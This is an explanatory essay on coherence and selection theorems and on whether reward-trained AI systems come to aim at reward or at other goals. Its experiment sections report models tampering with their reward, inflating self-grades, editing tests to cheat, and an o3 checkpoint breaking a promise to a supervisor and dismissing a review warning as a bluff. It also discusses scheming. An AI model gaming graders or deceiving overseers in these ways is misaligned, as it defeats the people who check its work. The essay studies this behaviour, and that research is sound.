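# Coherence theorems, selection theorems and whether reward-trained systems pursue goals

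## Reward, policy, utility and goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, and the training process scores the result with a number called the reward, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have long used it for game-playing programs and robots. They now also use it to improve language models' mathematics and programming, and to turn these models into agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step.

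Researchers in AI safety disagree about what training by reward produces. Some think it produces many learned responses, and that nothing in the method makes the trained system aim at anything. Their critics cite coherence theorems and selection theorems. Coherence theorems connect avoiding certain self-defeating choices with properties such as having a utility function, which scores outcomes from worse to better. Selection theorems concern the structure that a selection process, or a requirement to perform well, favours in the systems that pass it. Is training by reward, by itself, a reason to expect a system that aims at outcomes? If not, is reliable success across many environments a reason, because a system that achieves it must act as if it maximizes some utility function or must contain a model of the world?

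Whether reward-trained systems pursue goals matters for safety because a system that aims at an outcome will tend to find another route when the first is blocked, and its developers may not have foreseen that route.

### The basic terms

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the system has observed and done so far. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Reward is the number that determines which behaviour training makes more likely. A cleaning robot might receive a reward of 1 each time a bag of rubbish goes down a chute.

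A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Where outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a clean building has utility 10, a half-clean one 4 and a dirty one 0. A plan with an even chance of clean or dirty then has expected utility 5, and a maximizer prefers it to a plan that makes the building half clean for certain. Doubling all three numbers and adding 3 changes the totals to 13 and 11 and leaves the choice as it was. As Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out, a utility of 4.3 therefore means nothing alone; the numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express. (The freedom to rescale is part of the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.)

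Regret is how far a policy's performance falls short of the best policy's. It can be measured as a difference in expected utility, as in Levine's survey, or as a proportion, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) call a failure rate in *General agents contain world models*. For example, if the best possible policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, a system with a failure rate of at most 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time. Both measures compare a policy with the best one for that environment, so a low success rate at a nearly impossible task may involve very little regret.

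A world model is information sufficient to predict, within some error, what follows from each action in each state. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. If driving forward from the lobby leads to the corridor 95% of the time, an estimate of 90% is a model of that step with an error of 0.05. This definition doesn't require the system to contain a map or any other recognizable picture. A world model also doesn't rank outcomes, which the utility function does. Levine illustrates how the two combine with a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

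### One training step in numbers

Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both are numbers that are higher for better results. In the standard formulation that Abel and Ho describe, the reward function represents the agent's goal, but reward plays a different role in the calculations used to train the agent.

An example policy has two actions, left and right, and one parameter for each. The probability of an action is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that action's parameter, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the two parameters. With both parameters at 0, each action has probability 0.5. The policy now picks left and earns a reward of 1.

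A policy-gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that makes rewarded actions more probable. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) sets out the rule for this simple case. The parameter of the chosen action rises by the step size, times the reward minus a reference level or baseline, times one minus the action's probability. The parameter of the other action falls by the step size, times the same reward term, times that action's own probability. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0:

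- left: 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- right: 0 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- new probability of left: e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607) ≈ 0.73

A second rewarded choice of left would raise the probability to about 0.82. A reward of −1 at the first step would have lowered it to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The first update changed the two actions' logits by +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives this cancellation as a general property of the update rule, which redistributes probability among the actions.

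The reward appears in the rule that updates the parameters but not in the formula that turns parameters into actions. When the policy next acts, the calculation uses the 0.5 and −0.5 that the update produced, not the reward of 1 that it received. With a neural network, the policy takes in observations and computes a number for each action. The update works back through the network's parameters, so one rewarded action also changes behaviour in similar situations. The reward still multiplies the parameter change and is never an input to the policy. Alex Turner's argument that reward is not what trained systems optimize starts from this fact.

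On average, updates of this kind increase expected reward, so "reward maximizer" is a fair description of the training process. That doesn't settle whether the policy is one too. A designer could give the policy its reward as an observation, and a network might learn to predict reward from other things it observes. The update rule neither requires nor prevents this.

The same arithmetic shows how reward differs from utility. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change which option an agent chooses, but adding 10 to every reward while the baseline stays at 0 makes the first update raise the probability of the action taken from 0.5 to more than 0.9999. This would happen even if right would have earned just as much.

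### Three senses of having a goal

Saying that a system has a goal can mean that its behaviour can be written as maximizing a utility function. This sense, as-if maximization, concerns only how closely the system's behaviour matches a maximizer's. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a measure based on this idea. Under it, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that the hypothesis that it is maximizing cheese predicts its moves. They also describe a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good and a mouse that wanders at random does exactly as well as the best cheese-seeker. The measure handles this case by excluding any utility that the system cannot affect, but the case shows why a match alone is weak evidence of an aim.

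A second meaning is that the system reaches an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nate Soares, another writer on AI safety, uses "wanting" in this behavioural sense. Wanting of this kind comes in degrees and depends on which obstacles are considered. A thermostat brings a room back to temperature after somebody opens a window, but it fails Levine's harsher test, in which its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater. As the room cools, the thermostat sends the signal for more heat, which now runs the air conditioner and makes the room colder still.

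In the third sense, a system has a goal when its internal representation of an outcome causes its choice of actions. Abel and Ho emphasise that such goals control behaviour and combine with knowledge of the world. A runner whose goal is to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it, whereas a habit does not adjust to new facts in this way.

Psychologists test for the difference by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the behaviour that used to produce it declines. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave some rats injections that cause nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them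 sick. The usual interpretation is that the rats combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are bad. In a follow-up, Adams rewarded one group for 100 presses and another for 500. Devaluing the pellets sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second, so for these rats, more reward for pressing made it less dependent on its outcome.

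### Three cleaning robots

Suppose three robots are trained to clean the same office building. Each receives a reward of 1 whenever rubbish goes down a chute at the east end. By the end of training, all three behave the same way in every situation that came up in training. They pick up the rubbish, drive east along the main corridor and drop it down the chute.

The table robot follows a list that gives one response for each situation, such as "if in the lobby and carrying rubbish, drive east". The value robot stores a number for each square of floor, an estimate of the reward still to come from there, and moves to the neighbouring square with the highest number. If each step of delay cuts the estimate by a tenth, the squares leading to the chute have the values 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. The planning robot has a model of the building and a description of a target, which is rubbish in the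 chute. It searches the model for a series of actions that ends at the target and carries out the first one it finds that is short enough.

| | Behaviour fits a utility function | Reaches the outcome despite obstacles | Represented outcome causes the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table robot | Yes | Only for obstacles its table covers | No |
| Value robot | Yes | Only while its stored values hold | Doubtful: the numbers estimate reward and describe no outcome |
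| Planning robot | Yes | Yes, as long as its model is right | Yes |

The middle column hardly distinguishes the three robots inside the familiar building. Any of them returns to the chute if pushed into another room, because the table has an entry for that room and the value robot has numbers for the squares in it.

Now somebody locks a door in the main corridor, between the squares valued 0.73 and 0.81, and leaves open a longer route to the north. The table robot and the value robot both drive up to the door. The table robot keeps trying to go east. If the value robot can detect that the next square is out of reach, it moves to the best remaining neighbour, the 0.66 square behind it. The best neighbour of that square is the 0.73 square, so the robot moves back and forth between the two until further training has lowered the old values. The planning robot goes north as soon as its model includes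 the locked door.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated this kind of test in a grid maze. They let each algorithm learn about the barrier by running into it, then returned it to the start. A full model-based planner took the detour on its first attempt. A learner that stored values and looked one step ahead failed with every parameter setting. An intermediate design stored how often each location tends to follow every other location, and kept the rewards separately. It found its way to a newly placed reward without further practice but also failed the detour. So a system can pass a test that changes the value of an outcome and still lack a model good enough to replan when the routes change.

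The third column needs a different intervention. Suppose the building's manager decides that rubbish belongs in a sorting room. Changing the target description in the planning robot redirects all its trips, but the table robot has no such description, so its entries have to be changed one by one. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where such a description is, or whether one exists. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small programs meant to read the agent's position, the goal's location and the agent's planned moves from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To show that it causes the actions, a researcher has to alter it and see the behaviour change.

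Even for the planning robot, training does not settle which outcome the target describes. "Rubbish in the chute" and "no rubbish in front of the camera" lead to the same trips until someone installs a cupboard big enough to hide a bag. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem about the mouse, which might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. That conclusion goes further than the robot example supports, since a cupboard would distinguish the two targets, but the problem is still a good reason to be wary of inferring one particular goal from a limited set of observations.

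Either of the second and third senses can also apply without the other. A planning robot with an out-of-date map and no means of correcting it keeps driving into the locked door, as the table robot does, even though it represents its target well. A table robot could in principle match the planning robot in every arrangement of the building if its table had the right entries. Twenty doors, each open or locked, give 1,048,576 arrangements, and the table would need a separate set of responses for each, while the planning robot needs to register the state of twenty doors.

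## The view that reward leaves learned responses, not aims

The optimistic view starts from the fact that reward appears in the rule that updates a policy, not in the policy itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, built a longer argument on this fact in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay argues against the belief that a trained agent tries to maximize its reward, a belief Turner admits to having held through a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

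Almost any successful agent collects a lot of reward, so Turner defines a reward optimizer more narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A cleaning robot of this type would set its own reward counter to 1 if it could, and leave the rubbish on the floor. Because the definition concerns only choices, a system could meet it without representing reward internally.

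### Turner's argument

In a 2024 memo, Turner describes reward as a tool that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. Which computations this strengthens depends on what the network was computing at the time. In Turner's example, a person eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Similarly, when a robot earns reward for binning rubbish, it has just recognized the rubbish and moved its gripper, so training strengthens those routines. Training can strengthen reward-seeking only if something in the network was already seeking reward.

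Turner originally described reward as reinforcing only computations that already existed. Later in 2022, Turner corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and can also create new computations.

Turner argues that textbook convergence theorems don't show that real training would eventually produce reward-seeking. These theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm is sure to find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a rewarding state back to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, until the policy heads for that state from any distance. If such theorems applied to people, Turner replies, their brains would force them to cross the world for cocaine. Real systems don't explore as thoroughly as the theorems require, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

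The last step concerns a capable system that already steers towards getting rubbish into the bin. It can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is, so it doesn't press the button. This step assumes that the system represents an outcome, predicts how training would change its own behaviour and acts to protect the outcome. This step of Turner's argument that the system doesn't aim at reward therefore relies on the system aiming at something else.

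This is a reason to distinguish the claim that trained systems do not aim at reward from the further claim that they have no unified aim at all, only many responses that different situations trigger. Someone can accept the first claim, as Turner does, and still expect the systems to aim at something else, such as clean floors.

Coherence and selection arguments bear on whether a system has a unified aim, but they reveal little about what that aim is. A utility function can describe a robot that consistently pursues clean floors just as well as one that pursues a high number in its reward counter, and the structure a system needs to succeed does not determine which of the two it prefers. To find out whether a system aims at reward, researchers have to look at how training works and at tests in which getting reward and doing the task require different behavior.

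### Does selecting for reward produce reward-seekers?

Selecting for a quantity doesn't always produce something that aims at it. Turner uses evolution to make this point against the objection that training must favour systems that pursue reward because it keeps whatever raises reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives, but it produced people who care about food, status and their children, and who use contraception.

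The reply defeats the inference, but it gives little evidence about how likely AI is to seek reward. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive, whereas a language model has trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner also concedes that people provide some evidence for reward-seeking. Human brains probably learn by something like reinforcement, and Turner thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

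Turner's more direct answer is that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching goals and reaching red objects. It therefore doesn't favor reward-seeking over seeking goals or red objects.

But this holds only while reward always coincides with the things that usually accompany it, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 tasks and in 20 of them accepts only a wrong answer. A system that always solves the task earns 980, while one that always gives the answer the grader accepts earns 1,000. Critics of Turner's essay argued that, for systems with a sophisticated understanding of their situation, choosing whatever they expect to bring reward will tend to outscore trying to do the task. A defender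 can answer that training reinforces only what a system happens to try, and that trained systems miss a lot of reward that is hard to find by chance. How far this keeps a system from learning to pursue reward depends on how well it can work out what its grader will accept.

Even a faultless grader would not solve the problem, because the two systems would then score the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training would then have no way to penalize the system that tracks the grader. Turner uses the equal scores to show that reward-seeking has no advantage, but they also mean that it has no disadvantage.

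### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend the stronger claim that looking for a system's underlying aim is a mistake. They argue against a case for expecting scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims to gain power later. In the version they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, so training may well give it one of them.

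They object that this reasoning treats a goal as a part that training installs and that then explains the behaviour, a view they call goal realism. On their own view, goal reductionism, a system learns many heuristics that particular contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. If the system becomes self-aware, it may also sum up its own heuristics as a goal, but the behaviour still comes first. They recommend predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour its training data illustrates.

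They argue that a system whose goal could be swapped for any other would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present task and could not take shortcuts that work only for that task. Training a whole network for one job usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. A critic replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, yet organisms are highly modular.

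Belrose and Pope then describe a hospital planner that does contain an explicit objective. The system prompts a language model for N possible plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the scores, so the natural description, that it wants to avoid lawsuits, is incomplete. They argue that raising N would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than lead the planner to blackmail the administration into cancelling all surgery.

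The example does show that a system can search for a high score without pursuing an outcome in the world. But it is convincing largely because the classifier was designed to react to features of the written plan, and nothing in the system predicts what would happen if the hospital carried it out. A planner that used a world model to forecast lawsuits would be less likely to pick endless cleaning and more likely to find a plan that prevents them. The case against inner goals is therefore weaker for systems with good world models.

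Carlsmith replies that when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, part of the explanation is that they represent the destination and how the ticket gets them there. He worries that goal reductionism leaves this out. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a thin sense. But a model that reasons about how to reach explicitly represented goals, as a strategic human does, would have goals in a fuller sense.

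In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, since otherwise the change would have no practical consequences. This is plausible, but the possible situations include ones that nobody has tested. The table robot and the planning robot behaved identically throughout training but differently at the locked door, and the planning robot's stored target explains the difference. According to a reply on the essay's behalf in the discussion after publication, the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The remaining dispute is whether such a description identifies something inside the system that helps predict its behaviour in new situations.

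### A learner inside the network

Turner limits the 2022 argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the conclusion doesn't hold even for these methods, because they can train a network that itself learns from reward as it runs.

In Gwern's example, a network chooses between a left and a right lever. A simple network with no inputs, trained while the left lever gives reward, learns to choose left. If training stops and the levers' rewards are then swapped, it keeps choosing left. The same method can train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, in an environment where the rewards swap from time to time. This network also receives a record of its past rewards. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the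 other, even though its parameters are now fixed.

The number of failures the network needs before it changes levers can follow from probability theory. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the chance that they have just been swapped is 1 in 100. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so it multiplies the odds of a swap, initially 1 to 99, by four. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, which still favours staying. After four they are 256 to 99, and the other lever is more likely to bring a reward. A network that acts this way has, in effect, a model of its environment that it revises with each reward.

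Gwern is right that one can't tell from a learning rule what it will produce. Conversely, a planning algorithm can train a simple reflex that does no planning. The example falls short of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task and no choice could distinguish seeking reward from doing the task. But it does rule out one simple argument for the optimistic view, that the trained network has no aim because the update rule has none.

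### Gaming a task and aiming at the signal

By 2025, frequent reports of "reward hacking" by language models had led people to ask Turner whether the 2022 essay was wrong. Turner replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. Specification gaming is satisfying the stated test in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of making the program compute them. Reward optimization is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it.

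Specification gaming is common, but a system can learn an exploit without aiming at reward. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) measured specification gaming in models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and warns that rewards open to gaming can reinforce bad behaviour that spreads to other situations. In an OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Turner notes that training had directly reinforced the circling, whereas the worry about reward optimizers is that they will pursue the reward signal in ways training never reinforced.

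As evidence on tampering, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper in which Anthropic gradually nudged a Claude model towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This was reasonable support for the optimistic view at the time, but the model is now several generations old. The experiment also tested only for tampering, and, as Turner acknowledges, a system can choose its actions for the sake of reward without modifying the code that computes it.

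Turner has also withdrawn part of the original reasoning. In 2022 Turner assumed that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system had a concept of reward. But language models learn that concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The models may also have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and come to behave that way. For these reasons Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

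The prediction counts as wrong if a published result meets three conditions. The system must choose reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. This behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by deceiving the process that assigns it.

### Experiments in which reward and task come apart

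If tampering is available and always gives more reward than honest work, the policy with the most reward will tamper. Africa and Ting (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward.) In their case, tampering always gives a reward of 1, and honest work gives at most r on average, where r is less than 1. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing the task once and tampering from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so tampering from the start is worth at least 1 − r more.

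The proof concerns the best policy, which training may never reach, so Africa and Ting also trained two small language models. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. When that grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarizing task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-given grades on this task exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

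This is manipulation of the reward signal, but it doesn't require an aim. Writing a high grade earned reward, so the update rule made high grades more common, as it would any other rewarded response. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) has similar results for small reinforcement-learning agents. All 80 agents across four set-ups tampered. In one set-up, 1 of 20 agents solved the task when tampering was possible, and all 20 did when it was not. The best policy, computed for several variants of the environment, tampers once or twice and then goes on to the goal. If the trained agents faced similar trade-offs, they lost reward by fixating on tampering, which would make them look more like agents repeating a learned response than reward optimizers.

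The strongest evidence that training can make a model track its grader comes from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it predicts the grader will reward. To measure this, they fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers Python list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies write code in their own grader's preferred style, they are following the grader's preferences over the users'.

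The documents set the two parties against each other because, in earlier trials where they described one party at a time, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The team also tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

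They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one test, the model needs a tool to finish a coding task but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

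| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column uses the measure Højmark and colleagues apply to coding style. It is the difference between the logarithms of p/(1 − p) for each rate p, which keeps effects visible when rates are near 0% or 100%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each other party also tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties changed much less.

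Although specification gaming differs from reward-seeking, a separate result suggests that training that rewards gaming can increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned these cheats.

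*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which the model receives a request for an even number and a note indicating that an odd one will earn reward. Under many wordings, a late o3 checkpoint followed the note more often than an early one or the released o3. The late checkpoint also followed notes that used "score" or "grade" in place of "reward", but not "cost". It sometimes followed the note even after a warning that a human would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff.

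These experiments come closer to Turner's definition than tampering studies do. When the grader was supposed to reward honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant failing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect, however, that the documents made honesty more salient in general, so the difference between the experimental conditions is better evidence than either rate alone. The results still don't meet Turner's conditions. They come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the models followed what they took the grader to want without interfering with the signal. Still, the trend across training is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward leaves behind only task-related responses.

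Nobody has shown that these models value reward for itself. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports a model's written reasoning about maximizing "final reward". Turner lists several readings of such remarks, including that the model is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not separate seeking reward as an end from seeking it as a means. A model that sought reward as a means would have some further aim, which contradicts the claim that trained systems have none.

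Reward-seeking also varies with context. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Explicit reasoning about graders seems rare in everyday use. The *Toy Environment* discussion quotes figures showing that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. If cues about grading switch reward-seeking on and off, it could be another learned response of the kind Belrose and Pope describe, even if it responds to the grader.

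## Money pumps and what they prove

A system that seeks reward only in some contexts may aim at something else in others. Some writers on AI safety doubt that a very capable system could stay that way, because an agent whose choices conflict wastes things it wants. Their standard example is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

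### A pump in numbers

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, but only 7 units. Two more rounds leave it with 1. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

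Someone with circular preferences can lose out even when nobody is exploiting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, retells an example about travel in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Somebody who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this simple pump, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose refusing an offer ends the trading. The agent can see that if it reached the third offer holding B, it would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and three units poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and one unit poorer. The agent prefers the second outcome, so it pays once for C, which it wanted more than A, and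 stops.

Gustafsson repairs the pump by changing the offers. The agent again holds A, but now accepting any offer ends the trading. The first offer is to pay one unit and keep A, the second is to swap A for B at no charge, and the third is to swap A for C at no charge. The agent would accept the third offer, so at the second it is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first it is therefore choosing between paying one unit to keep A and ending up with B, so it pays. Foresight leads the agent to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

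### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Avoiding cycles isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Their result needs four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
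- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance p of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

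An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery by expected utility in the same order as the agent does.

The utilities come from the agent's preferences. In the office building example, a clean building gets utility 1 and a dirty one gets 0. The axioms imply that the agent is indifferent between a half-clean building for certain and some gamble between clean and dirty. If that gamble has a 40% chance of clean, half-clean gets utility 0.4, which matches the 4 it had on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. Independence then lets the gamble replace the half-clean building in any larger lottery. A coin toss between half-clean and dirty becomes a 20% chance of clean, so its utility is 0.2. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces this way to some chance of a clean building, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

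The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent's preferences but gives no reason to expect a real agent to fit either. Exploitation and dominated strategies don't appear in its axioms or its conclusion.

### The coherence argument

Money pumps are supposed to supply that reason. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

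1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that another available strategy never does worse than and sometimes beats.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

Yudkowsky makes the first premise plausible with a series of examples. In one, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, the same money could have saved more lives. Setting aside purchases too large for the budget, an administrator who never makes this kind of mistake will behave as if a life had a consistent price.

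Another example concerns independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With u for utility, the first preference requires

u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m) + 0.1 u($0).

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 u($0) gives

0.5 u($1m) + 0.5 u($0) > 0.45 u($5m) + 0.55 u($0),

which is the opposite of the second preference. To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss that decides whether the person gets to play at all. Before the toss, the person faces the 50% and 45% gambles and pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the coin allows play, the person now faces $1 million for certain against a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving it alone would have saved one penny or two, depending on the coin.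 As with the first pump, someone who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, so a convincing version needs a more careful design.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. His essay points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. He also warns that the hospital example doesn't show that the administrator had a dollar figure in mind, since someone who shuffled the purchases until no further life could be saved would produce the same pattern.

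### Thornley's objection

According to Thornley, nobody has proved the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and neither is Leonard Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. For example, someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance will trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They end up with 0.8 apples however the coin lands.

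Wald's theorem comes closest to proving that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences.

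That leaves the money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose over time. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Without it, an agent has no utility function of the required kind, and Gustafsson assumes it in all his money pumps for the other three axioms.

Completeness requires more than that an agent choose something when it has to. It rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a way of not preferring either option that differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided after somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

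The pump against such gaps uses three options: A is the egg, B is the album and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. Somebody offers it B in exchange for A, then A− in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley's answer is that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps the album. Since it doesn't prefer A− to B, it isn't passing up anything it would rather have.

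Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. The policy forbids B, which would be a problem only if the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A. An agent that can't see ahead may still lose money, but its ignorance is enough to explain the loss.

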